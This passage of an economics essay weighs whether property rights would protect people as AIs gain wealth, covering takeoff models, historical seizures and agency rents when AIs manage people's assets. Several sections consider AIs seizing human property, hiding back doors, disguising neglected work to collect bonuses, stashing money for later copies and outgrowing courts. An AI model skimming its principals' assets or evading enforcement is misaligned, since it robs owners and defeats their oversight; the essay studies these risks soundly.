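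A single dominant AI would have nobody to coordinate with or fear, so Assadi accepts that property rights would do little to restrain it. One AI could become dominant if AIs improved their own software very quickly. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If *r* is 2, a doubling of research makes software four times as efficient, so AIs on the same chips can do research four times as fast. The next doubling needs twice as much research but takes half the time, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

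Assadi thinks it is about equally likely that *r* in AI has recently been above or below 1. But recent progress also relied on more chips and data, which couldn't grow much during such a rapid takeoff, so he gives an explosion of this kind a 5–10% chance. He expects AIs to surpass people in some skills long before others, so the two would have to work together for years under shared laws. His examples of tasks AIs did badly, such as booking flights, describe the models of late 2025, so they are weak evidence about how long this period will last.

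Assadi doubts that AIs will ever coordinate so perfectly that they could do without property rights and simply agree on who gets what. Even rational parties can fail to reach a deal when each has private information or can't commit to keeping its word. Reading each other's code may not solve this, since nobody fully understands how a neural network makes decisions. The AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

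Assadi also doubts that better coordinators would want to rob worse ones. Amazon uses contracts and software that a beach ice cream seller couldn't follow, but it doesn't take his cart. Borrowing a point from Katja Grace, Assadi argues that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean pipes.

Filan replied that pigs plainly don't want to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never considered that more powerful minds might one day follow their example. AIs, by contrast, would know that more capable AIs were coming. But fear of setting a bad precedent hasn't had much effect on people who work on AI risk, although they have thought a great deal about more powerful minds. Filan observed that most of them don't seem to be vegetarians either.

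The remaining possibility is that AIs keep property rights for themselves and deny them to people. Assadi sees no special reason why a future conflict should set AIs against people, since mixed groups of people and AIs could just as easily oppose each other. He thinks denying AIs rights makes this division more likely, because it gives all AIs a common grievance. In Haiti in 1804, for example, after a successful slave revolt, the new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French. If this is right, the state laws that exclude every AI from legal personhood may encourage a division that people should want to avoid.

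### What past seizures suggest

Assadi's main evidence that seizure ruins economies comes from Russia. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. In the interview, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg together lost almost 60% of their population. Lenin soon allowed some private property again.

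Russia was also fighting a civil war, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the collapse the seizures caused. The Bolsheviks took from people whose work they needed, and a peasant who expects soldiers to take the harvest has a reason to plant less. Shareholders who have stopped working can't reduce output that way, so robbing them would damage the economy only if it frightened the AIs that did the work.

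When stronger societies conquered weaker ones, they rarely took everything. Some Indian royal families kept land throughout British rule. Assadi's argument fits the Cherokee less well. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, and then to give up most of their territory in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokee adopted this kind of farming and modelled their government on that of the United States. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's administration broke treaties with them and forced them to move west.

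Assadi considers the Cherokee removal irrational even for the United States, because it gave other tribes good reason to fight rather than negotiate, which made later wars more costly. But white Americans didn't conclude that their own farms were next, because the racial line was clear enough that the country could rob one group and go on protecting everyone else's property. The Cherokee were removed even though they had joined the American system, which is roughly what Assadi hopes people and AIs will do together.

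Jefferson's plan is hardly reassuring either. Assadi thinks that it was economically rational, though not necessarily just, and that the tribes might have needed only about a tenth of their land once they changed how they farmed. Even if AIs have reason not to take everything people own, they could still take most of it.

Tasmania comes closest to a total seizure. In the early 19th century, British colonists killed many of the island's Aboriginal people and took their land, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island. Their descendants live in Tasmania today. Assadi attributes the outcome to a very large difference in technology and the lack of any shared legal system. He concludes that people are in most danger if a powerful and separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society, and safer if many kinds of AI develop slowly within human society.

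Filan also worries about a chain reaction. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure. If 100 AIs decide independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one will try. With 500, the chance is 92%. A single success could convince the others that property is no longer safe, which would give them less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

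He puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% even if AIs have property rights, and he thinks it might be twice as high if they don't. These numbers are his own judgement.

### Grace on what keeps law stable

Katja Grace asked why majorities don't rob minorities more often now, and whether the same reasons would apply to AIs. She found two reasons that don't depend on human nature. The first is that anyone planning a seizure has to recruit a majority without alerting people who would punish the plotters, and each new recruit makes discovery more likely. The second, which Hanson also gave in the case of retirees, is that a successful seizure makes the next one easier.

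Two other reasons, compassion and conformity, may be specific to humans. Grace thinks the safety of the elderly is poor evidence for the power of law, because most people wouldn't want to rob them anyway. The treatment of criminals and hated minorities is a better test. They often lose property, sometimes under the guise of justice. She believes they usually still do better than they would without law, but says she hasn't studied the question extensively.

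Assadi offers some evidence that property doesn't depend on instinct. Many hunter-gatherer groups force successful hunters to share their kills, and may ridicule, shun or even murder those who refuse. Modern property law allows much more inequality, so something other than innate human values must support it. This makes it more plausible that AIs could support property law too, but doesn't show that they would include people in it.

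Grace thinks a seizure becomes easier when a few agents hold most of the power. Three agents that are stronger than everyone else combined can agree on a plan far more easily than millions can. Even with a billion AIs, three parties might therefore be enough to organise a seizure if the AIs were copies of three models and each model's copies shared its goals.

A clear boundary between victims and everyone else also makes a seizure easier. Potential attackers can predict which side others will take, and can treat the robbery as a special case that nobody will repeat. Grace, like Hanson, therefore favours close ties between robots and people. She would also like to see many kinds of robots, including some that are part human. She thinks separate laws for people and robots would be a terrible start, and the history of the Cherokee supports this view.

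### Voting and taxing people out of their property

AIs might be able to take people's wealth legally. One critic of the idea that property rights will protect people imagines eight trillion AIs that do all the work, alongside eight billion people who do none. The AIs could vote for taxes on land, other property or even atoms, and keep raising them until people could no longer afford to live. The critic notes that his own flat could hold several hundred server racks, and that he couldn't afford to stay there if a land tax reflected what AIs would pay for the space.

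A defender of property rights replied that people could own index funds, which would grow with the economy, and that taxes might rise more slowly than the funds' value. He also argued that AIs that taxed people out of existence would set a precedent for others to do the same to them.

That second reply is weaker against taxes than against outright theft, because countries tax wealth and redistribute the proceeds without destroying confidence in property. Suppose a government taxes all wealth at a yearly rate *τ* and divides the revenue equally among people and AIs. If *p* is the human fraction of the population and the two groups' wealth otherwise grows at the same rate, the human share of wealth after *t* years is

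$$s_t = p + (s_0 - p)\,e^{-\tau t}$$

With the critic's numbers, people are about 0.1% of the population. If they start with half of all wealth and the tax rate is 2%, their share falls to about 25% after 35 years and 10% after 80, and approaches 0.1% in the long run. The tax treats every owner alike, and each person receives the same payment as each AI. AIs could push the human share even lower by making more copies of themselves to collect payments.

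This requires AIs to have a claim on public money and enough political power to secure it. People could let AIs own property without giving them votes, as they already do with companies. But companies influence tax law in many ways without voting, and AIs that owned half of all wealth could presumably do the same.

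## What AIs could gain by managing other people's assets

An AI might run an investment fund, buy supplies for a hospital or manage a family's savings while people hold legal title to the assets. Hanson's fourth condition is that AIs will be close to such decisions. If an owner can't see what an AI does or knows, the AI may be able to keep some of the gains as an agency rent.

Such rents could matter even if competition pushes AIs' wages down to subsistence, because agency rents don't always disappear when many agents want the same job. Like wages, these rents would matter most while AIs own little.

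### Paying for work that nobody can see

Economists often explain agency rents with a model of hidden effort. Suppose an owner hires an agent to run a project that either succeeds or fails. Effort costs the agent 10 dollars and raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%. The owner sees the result but not the effort. The agent has no money, so the owner can pay it a bonus for success but can't fine it for failure.

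A bonus of 12 dollars might seem enough, since an agent that made the effort would receive 10.80 dollars on average. But an idle agent would receive 7.20 dollars on average and have no costs, so the agent would stay idle. Effort raises the chance of getting the bonus by only 30 percentage points. It is worth 10 dollars to the agent only if the bonus is at least

$$b = \frac{10}{0.9 - 0.6} \approx 33.3$$

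The owner pays a bonus that averages 30 dollars for effort that costs the agent 10, so the agent keeps a rent of 20. The owner can't reduce this rent, because the agent could get 20 dollars on average from the same bonus by doing nothing.

If effort costs *c*, and the chance of success is *p* with effort and *q* without it, the rent is

$$\frac{c\,q}{p-q}$$

| Chance of success without effort | Smallest bonus that works | Average pay | Rent |
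|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $100.00 | $90.00 | $80.00 |
| 60% | $33.33 | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| 30% | $16.67 | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| 10% | $12.50 | $11.25 | $1.25 |
| 0% | $11.11 | $10.00 | $0 |

Monitoring can reduce the rent even when it doesn't reveal the agent's effort directly. If better checks cut an idle agent's chance of success from 60% to 10%, the rent falls from 20 dollars to 1.25. The owner then pays 18.75 dollars less on average, which is the most the owner should spend on the checks.

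An owner may also decide that the agent's effort is too expensive. If success is worth 60 dollars, effort adds 18 dollars of value on average and costs the agent 10. But the owner would have to pay 30 dollars to get it, so the owner pays nothing and accepts a 60% chance of success. The agent earns no rent, and the 8 dollars that effort would have gained is lost. Hanson calls this sort of loss agency failure, and it makes people poorer without making AIs richer.

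*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a similar example about a gold mine. A miner's effort costs 10 dollars and raises the chance of finding 2,000 dollars' worth of gold, rather than 500, from one-third to two-thirds. The paper sets the bonus at 100 dollars, but by its own numbers 30 would be enough. The miner's rent would then be 10 dollars, out of an average find of 1,500. The rent is small because it depends on the cost of effort and how clearly the result reveals that effort, not on the price of gold.

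### Why competition may not remove the rent

Wei Dai asked why hidden effort should produce a rent at all. If a job pays 20 dollars more than it costs to do, another agent should offer to do it for less. He suspected that any remaining rent would come from a lack of competition.

In the hidden-effort model, an agent can't win the job by accepting a smaller bonus. With a bonus of 25 dollars, effort would add only 7.50 dollars to the agent's average pay, so the owner would know it would be idle. The hired agent therefore still earns the rent even if thousands of identical agents apply.

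Agents with money could also compete by paying for the job upfront. An agent that pays a fee of 20 dollars and receives 33.33 for success just covers the cost of its effort on average. A bond works equally well. The agent deposits 20 dollars, which the owner keeps if the project fails and returns with another 13.33 dollars if it succeeds. On average, the agent gains 12 dollars from success and loses 2 from failure, leaving the 10 that its effort costs.

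Wei Dai was therefore right that hidden effort alone doesn't guarantee a rent. The agent must also be too poor to pay a fee or a fine, or the law must prevent the owner from collecting one. An AI without property is too poor to pay. If it saved its rents, it could eventually afford a bond, and competition could then remove the rent, so agency rents might give an AI its first savings without making it rich.

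Hadfield and Koh point out that if AIs became legal persons, they would need assets that a court could seize. Property rights would thus reduce what AIs could gain by managing other people's assets, while making it easier for them to keep other earnings. An owner could also threaten to shut an AI down, which would work like a fine if the AI wanted to keep running. But as Salib and Goldstein argue, the threat is weak if the AI expects its owner to shut it down anyway.

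Copying could also help owners. Suppose one AI runs 1,000 unrelated projects like the one above. About 900 should succeed if the AI makes an effort, and about 600 if it doesn't. The owner could pay a single sum of $10,500 if at least 880 succeed, which an idle AI would almost never achieve. The AI's rent would then be well under a dollar per project. This works only if the projects fail for unrelated reasons. If one market crash could ruin them all, the owner would learn much less from the number of successes.

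### Whether an AI would mind the effort

People want a reward for effort partly because they dislike work. Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers might give AIs goals that remove any wish to shirk, which would make bonuses and monitoring unnecessary. In the model, the agent would then lose nothing by making an effort, and the rent would be zero. But designers can't be sure of succeeding, and an AI that wanted computing power for something else would have less of it left after working on the owner's task.

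*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats computing power as the hidden effort. An agent decides which language model to use and how much text the model may generate, and each extra bit of text improves the work less than the last. If customers pay for the amount of computing, the agent has little reason to use it well, so the paper proposes giving the agent a fraction of the value it produces instead. In tests with six pairs of openly available models, simple learning programs playing the owner and the agent settled close to the contracts that theory predicted. These programs were instructed to maximise a payoff, so the tests don't show that AIs want money.

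Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how much language models will do for others when the reward is small. Each player can either earn points from its own work or spend points to discover a danger to another player, whom it can then warn. The team earns points if everyone chooses well. In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied the model's share of the team reward and the number of points it had to spend to look for the danger. When looking required 0.10 points, it benefited the model only if the model's share was above 45%.

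GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely, never looking when its share was just below the break-even point and always looking when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the cases where looking reduced its own score, and Claude Opus 4.8 looked in 46.3%. All three understood the payoffs perfectly, and some of their explanations described preventing harm to the other player as more important than the lost points.

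An agent that behaved like Fable 5 in this version would need no bonus, so it would earn no rent. But Fable 5 was much less helpful in the full game, where it had to relay a warning and other players had to use it. It looked in 56% of episodes when looking was free and in only 6% when it had to give up 0.15 points to look. The points existed only within the game, so the experiment is better evidence of how models treat an assigned score than of whether they would take real resources for themselves.

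### Hanson on smarter agents

Christiano's *What failure looks like* led to a dispute over how large AIs' rents might become. Hanson (2019) replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano seemed to expect losses from delegation to grow until people were far worse off than before. Hanson thinks rents are more likely to grow roughly in proportion to the value people get from their agents. If that value doubles, the rents roughly double too, and people are still better off.

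He lists many things that economists have found to make delegation harder. They include noisy information about results, impatience, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. For AIs, some of these pull in opposite directions, since copies of a model are easy to replace but may also find it easy to coordinate. (Hanson also lists principals who can threaten more extreme outcomes, but in the hidden-effort model bigger threats reduce the rent.)

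Smarter agents would not necessarily earn larger rents, meaning pay beyond what it takes to get them to do the work. Most models of delegation already assume agents that reason perfectly, and they typically find modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune. He doubts the child would be worse off if all the candidates became smarter.

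This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In most of the models, the owner also reasons perfectly, so they can't show what happens when the agent is much smarter than the owner. Economists haven't found that smarter agents are worse, but that could be because hardly anyone has looked.

The hidden-effort model suggests that greater intelligence could raise or lower the rent. Suppose a smarter agent is better at making neglected work look successful, so that it gets the bonus 80% of the time without effort instead of 60%. The rent rises from 20 dollars to 80. But if the smarter agent also finds the work easier, so that effort costs it only 2.50 dollars, the rent falls back to 20. Whether smarter agents take more depends on whether they improve faster at disguising neglect or at doing the work, and on how much better the owner gets at checking.

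### Armstrong on agents nobody can punish

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne to his uncle and protector, who became Richard III. The Empress Dowager Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, ruled for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him.

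Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions. A fund manager who steals may go to prison, so their best option may be to take a modest economic rent, but a regent who controls the army can take the whole kingdom. If AIs became too powerful for courts and police to punish, results about enforceable contracts would no longer apply to them.

Armstrong added that advisers have also deposed many adult emperors, kings and tsars. One reader replied that only a higher rate of betrayal among child rulers would suggest that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely. Another reader thought Hanson was asking about the average case when the danger lay in the worst one. Smarter agents might make most owners richer and still cause more damage when they fail.

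The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on AIs that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. An owner with the legal right to recover money from an AI might therefore never discover that any was missing.

### Carlier and Davidson on what the models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his scenario required exceptionally large rents, and asked economists what existing models could show about it. They concluded that the models are consistent with AIs earning some rents but give little indication of how much. They first wrote that agents would inevitably earn rents, but weakened this claim after a question from Wei Dai.

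They found that a small change in the models' assumptions can change the answer completely. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. They expect rents to rise if AIs' tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and to fall if copying AIs increases competition. An AI might take its rent as extra computing time instead of money.

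Carlier and Davidson thought Armstrong's objection applied only to some futures. Courts could probably enforce contracts while AIs were about as capable as people, and loyal AIs might help enforce them later. They added that people would stop using AIs if contracts with them became unenforceable. A reader doubted that people would notice quickly enough. The hidden-effort model gives this doubt some support, because an owner who sees only the results can't tell bad luck from idleness.

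They also warned against using rents to measure every harm. If a bodyguard saves their wages, buys a gun and shoots their employer, the wages may have included no rent. Similarly, a small agency rent could pay for something much more harmful than the rent itself.

Hanson replied that he had said anyone who thinks AIs are radically different from other agents should have to argue for it. He had never called the literature strong evidence against large rents. Critics can fault any economic theory for unproven assumptions, so he doesn't think that complaint justifies ignoring thousands of papers. He also defended models in which the owner is unaware of some of the agent's options. Economists had told Carlier and Davidson that people learn little from such models because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand, which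 is still useful.

In 2023 he repeated in Quillette that the literature doesn't support the fear that rents will grow with the gap in intelligence. He is right that nobody has shown this, but few models include such a gap, so the lack of a result is weak evidence that rents won't grow. A forecast of AI wealth should therefore allow for both small and large rents.

### What human managers keep

Evidence about people can at least show how much agents take when courts work and the principal is about as intelligent as the agent. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy found in 1990 that for every $1,000 that shareholders of large American companies gained or lost, the chief executive's wealth changed by only about $3.25. An executive who wasted $1 million of the company's money on a private jet would therefore lose about $3,250.

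Executives also receive rewards they didn't earn. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2001) compared gains that managers could influence with gains from luck, such as an oil company's gains when the world oil price rises. Pay rose about as much with luck as with performance in general. Companies with a large shareholder on the board paid 23% to 33% less for luck, which suggests that supervision reduces unearned pay but doesn't eliminate it.

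Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008) offer some support for Hanson's idea that agents' gains grow in line with the activity. The pay of American chief executives and the market value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. At any one time, though, the head of a company ten times as large earns only about twice as much. Gabaix and Landier attribute both patterns to competition for talented managers, so much of this pay may not be rent.

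Investment managers take a fraction of the assets they manage. Kenneth French (2008) estimated that investors in American shares spent 0.67% of the market's value each year between 1980 and 2006 on trying to beat the market. They can't all beat it, because together they own the market. Most of this money probably paid for salaries, research and trading, but investors still lost it. In 2015 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that savers whose advisers had conflicts of interest earned about one percentage point a year less as a result.

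### A fee of 1% a year for fifty years

A loss of 1% a year sounds small. Suppose a family invests 100,000 dollars for 50 years at 5% a year. Without fees it ends with about 1,147,000 dollars. If a manager takes 1% of the balance at the end of each year, the family ends with

$$100{,}000 \times (1.05 \times 0.99)^{50} \approx 694{,}000 \text{ dollars.}$$

The fee has cost the family almost 40% of what it would have had. Suppose the manager is an AI that saves every fee and invests it at the same return. After 50 years, the AI owns the other 453,000 dollars, and after 69 years it owns as much as the family. These shares don't depend on the rate of return, or on spending if the family and the AI spend the same fraction of their wealth.

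If AIs managed all human wealth on these terms, their share of the world's wealth would follow the same path. The growth gap would start out enormous and then shrink, because it equals the fee divided by the AIs' share:

$$G = \frac{f}{s_A}$$

With a fee of 1%, the gap between the growth rates of AIs' and people's wealth is 100 percentage points when AIs own 1% of all wealth, 10 points when they own 10%, and 2 points when they own half. AIs' share rises much faster this way than through the patience advantage in the earlier example, which took 184 years to raise it from 1% to half.

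But most of a real fee would pay for running the AI. If nine-tenths of the 1% went to chips and electricity, the family would still have $694,000 after 50 years, but the AI would have only $45,000, or about 6% of their combined wealth. The rest of the fees would have gone to the owners of the chips and power stations.

The total cost could be higher than 1%, because AIs may delegate to other AIs. Rauba and colleagues explain that a supervising AI may not see the documents, reasoning or internal workings behind another AI's answer. If three layers of managers each took 1% of the assets a year, after 50 years the family would have about 22% of what it would have had without fees. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds only if loyal AI help costs people little extra, so even modest rents could eventually undermine it.

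### Agents that negotiate for people

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. The agents then bargained with each other for a week without consulting anyone. Each participant had a budget of 100 dollars. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the participants later exchanged the goods.

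Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a substantial difference given an average price of about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

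People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated its deals 4.06 on average, while Opus's deals averaged 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher prices those people had asked for.

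The extra money went to the people Opus represented, so none of it was an agency rent. But the ratings show why an agent might be able to take one. If owners can't tell that a bike sold for $27 too little, they probably couldn't tell if their agent kept the $27. This was a small experiment with volunteers from one AI company, and people might check more carefully when selling a house.

One agent bought itself 19 ping-pong balls for 3 dollars after its user told it to buy itself a gift for under 5 dollars. The balls were a gift rather than a rent because the user had agreed to the purchase. Anthropic keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf.

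### Agents that serve someone else

An agent that fails its user may be serving a company. Some AI shopping assistants, for example, could earn money for a platform by steering customers towards particular products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that a user could remove the sponsorship's effect in every model with a prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words). But the researchers don't expect such prompts to protect users from harmful sponsored products.

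Bias can also enter before the assistant recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that chooses which questions to ask. Suppose a platform earns most from a laptop with a long battery life. The assistant could ask how much the customer cares about battery life and never ask about weight. The customer answers truthfully, and a separate program with no data on what the platform earns recommends the laptop that best fits the answers. An inspector checking only this program would find nothing wrong. The test uses artificial customers, so it can show how the bias would work but not how much real shoppers lose.

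In both cases, the user loses and the platform or advertiser gains, so the money stays with people. The same is true if a developer trains an AI financial adviser to recommend the developer's own funds. Evidence that AI agents are disloyal to their users therefore does not yet suggest that AIs will become rich.

To gain from managing other people's assets, an AI would have to want resources for its own goals and be able to keep them after the task ended. If an owner switches an agent off after each job, the agent can't save what it gains unless it hides the money where a later copy can find it. The agents in Pinter's model save nothing. The language models in Nof1's trading contest had no way to keep the money they managed, so the contest tested their skill, not their honesty.

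Carlier and Davidson suggest looking at how much enslaved people managed to keep, since people will at first own the AIs that work for them. In a close precedent from Roman law, a master could let a slave manage a *peculium*, a fund that legally belonged to the master but that the slave could build up and sometimes use to buy freedom. Masters had reason to allow this, because slaves ran businesses better when they expected to keep some of the gains. An owner who can't watch an AI closely might let it keep money for the same reason.

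## What a falling share would do to human living standards and influence

Suppose people own 99 units of wealth that grow by 3% a year, and AIs own one unit that grows by 13%. After 50 years, people have 434 units and AIs have 451. Human wealth is 4.4 times as large as before, but the human share has fallen from 99% to about 49%.

Those units could measure how many manufactured goods the wealth would buy. Robots can keep making more of these, so AIs can have plenty without leaving people with fewer. Land is harder to expand, and so is energy in the short run. AIs that want room for data centres and power to run them will bid against people for both. If everything people need became 4% more expensive each year relative to manufactured goods, their purchasing power after 50 years would be

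$$\left(\frac{1.03}{1.04}\right)^{50} \approx 0.62$$

times what it was at the start. They would be able to buy about 38% less of what they needed, despite owning 4.4 times as much.

Few people would spend all their money on land and energy. The table assumes that a family always spends the same fraction of its budget on them and that other prices stay the same.

| Fraction of budget spent on land and energy | Purchasing power after 50 years |
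|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 times the start |
| 30% | 2.4 times |
| 75% | About the same |
| 100% | 0.6 times |

Poor families can't always hold that fraction steady, because everyone needs some heating and some space. If the minimum takes 30% of a family's income today, it would take all of it after about 125 years at these rates, or after 53 years if it takes 60% today.

A 4% annual rise in land prices is plausible at first. If land takes a constant fraction of all spending by people and AIs, its price rises as fast as total wealth, which grows by an average of 4.5% a year over the first 50 years. That rate then climbs towards 13% as AIs come to own nearly everything. After a century, people could buy 19 times as many manufactured goods as at the start but would hold less than 1% of all wealth. They could rent only about 1% as much land, because the amount people can buy of anything in fixed supply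 depends on their share of wealth.

History is more encouraging. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell points out that people have repeatedly found substitutes for scarce resources. They moved from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar, and learned to farm with less land. Natural resources still earn less than 5% of all income.

If people own the land, they receive the higher rents, and their wealth grows faster than the 3% in the example. A family that owns its home is protected from rising rents, but Patel and Trammell doubted in their interview that an ordinary house would gain much value from automation. Its value comes largely from being near other people, which a data centre doesn't need.

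### Insurance against sudden job loss

The average can rise 4.4-fold while many people end up with nothing. Hanson fears that wage earners could starve after a sudden transition, and *Robots took most jobs insurance* explains how his proposed insurance would work.

The plan needs a precise definition of the disaster, and Hanson suggests a fall in labour force participation, the fraction of adults who have or are looking for a job, from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years and before a fixed date. Someone buys ordinary assets, such as global funds of shares, bonds and property, and splits each into two claims. One claim turns into the asset if the disaster happens by the date, and the other if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay out, so their prices should add up to the price of the asset.

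For example, a fund share worth 100 dollars might be split into two claims that sell for 5 and 95 dollars. Workers buy the 5-dollar claims. If robots take most jobs, each of these claims becomes a full fund share, which its owner can sell to pay for food and rent. Otherwise, the investors who paid 95 dollars get a full share at a discount. The assets are there from the start, so workers don't have to rely on an insurance company surviving the crisis. Hanson adds that the prices of claims with different dates would show when investors expect mass job losses. They would be only a rough guide, because a claim's price also depends on how much the assets would be worth afterwards.

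Hanson estimates that insuring a job that pays 30,000 dollars a year against a 1% yearly risk of loss would cost about 300 dollars a year. At fair odds, this buys a payout of 30,000 dollars, which replaces only one year's wages. To replace those wages permanently at a 5% return, a worker would need 600,000 dollars, and insurance for that much would cost about 6,000 dollars a year. If automation raised returns to 30%, 100,000 dollars would be enough, and the insurance would cost about 1,000 dollars a year.

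Trammell similarly expects technology that could do most work to bring high interest rates or rapidly falling prices. Even small savings would then buy a lot, but someone with no savings would still have nothing.

The insurance also wouldn't cover a slow decline. If participation fell from 60% to 15% over 20 years, workers would receive nothing. Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, considers a slow "drip" of job losses one of the worst scenarios politically. Machines replaced American telephone operators over about 20 years from 1920, and many ended up in worse-paid work. He thinks governments respond quickly to a sudden jump in unemployment, as they did during the COVID pandemic, but may neglect a gradual rise. Hanson's plan would therefore pay out in crises where governments are most likely to help anyway, although some governments might lack the money if most AI businesses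 were abroad.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. Nobody has set up this insurance yet. Regulations may prevent the sale of such claims to workers, and Hanson says he hasn't persuaded any of the many people he knows who worry about AI to pursue the idea.

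### Work that people want a person to do

People might keep earning wages even if machines could do everything, because some buyers want a person to do the work. A concert by human musicians is one example. Trammell shows how even a mild preference of this kind could preserve labour's share of income. In his model, a consumer's satisfaction from machine-made goods *K* and human work *L* is

$$u = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

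Machines can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work can never add more than one. But once people have plenty of machine-made goods, each doubling of the supply cuts the value of an additional good by more than half. Prices follow that value, so total spending on machine-made goods eventually falls. If *L* stays at 1, workers receive 9% of all spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10.

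Imas thinks this could apply to many ordinary jobs. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to a machine but still deliver the news in person, and patients might pay extra for that. He and his colleagues tested the idea by asking people how much real money they would pay for an art print. When only one copy existed, people offered much more if they thought a person, rather than an AI, had made it. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print, but the number of copies didn't change their offers for the AI-made one.

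The experiment suggests that people pay for a connection with a particular artist, and that much of the premium may disappear when a product is no longer unique. Imas says economists don't yet have the data to tell how strong the preference is across most jobs.

Trammell expects human work to lose most of its share of income anyway, because machines will supply many kinds of products rather than just one that people eventually tire of. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that singers would one day earn nearly all income, because everyone would have enough horses, cheese and yurts. People instead invented cars and smartphones, and arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1% of the American economy today. Coca-Cola's original drink has similarly fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20%, as companies invented alternatives.

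Other things could stay scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and whatever helps a buyer defeat a rival. If the side with the bigger army nearly always wins a war, governments may never feel they have enough weapons. Some people may always want more years of life, or more money for good causes.

Time is another limit, because human company takes up hours that a person could spend on something else. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might not watch a human performer even for free, and wages could then fall in absolute terms. If that doesn't happen, Trammell thinks wages may well rise even as labour's share approaches zero, because people could still gain from trading with machines.

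All this assumes that people are the buyers. Imas, asked about independent AIs that spend on their own welfare, said he saw no reason to expect them to prefer dealing with humans. Suppose people spend 60% of their income on other people's work, and AIs spend nothing on it. Human wages are then 30% of all spending when people do half of the spending, and 0.6% when people do 1% of it.

Wages could still grow in absolute terms as long as human spending did. But payments from one person to another don't change the total wealth that humans own. To slow the fall in the human share through work, people would have to sell something to AIs. Patel thinks this could be difficult even where people had some advantage, because human workers would seem slow and unreliable in businesses designed around machines that think thousands of times faster.

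The preference could also fade among human buyers. Trammell argued that people who never tire of what machines can make have more reason to save, so they could eventually own most human wealth. Imas suggested that evolution might instead strengthen the preference, since people who like human company are more likely to have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future.

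### Sharing out the income from machines

If people can't live on wages, they will have to live on income from machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares ways to share that income. In its model, production combines physical capital, including robots and computer chips, with cognitive work by people or AI software, and neither produces much without the other.

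As long as some essential tasks still need a person, workers keep a stable share of income in the long run. Once AI can do them all, cognitive work becomes abundant and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. Suppose cognitive work and physical capital each earn half of all income at first, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If cognitive work then grows tenfold relative to physical capital, physical capital's share rises to 91%, and if it grows a hundredfold, to 99%. The software earns almost nothing because there is so much of it.

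This result requires cognitive work to keep growing faster than physical capital. But Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which by their formula would hold capital's share steady below 100%. AI companies with little competition might also keep charging high prices for software. So the model is evidence that owners of chips and robots could receive most income, but weaker evidence that they would receive nearly all of it.

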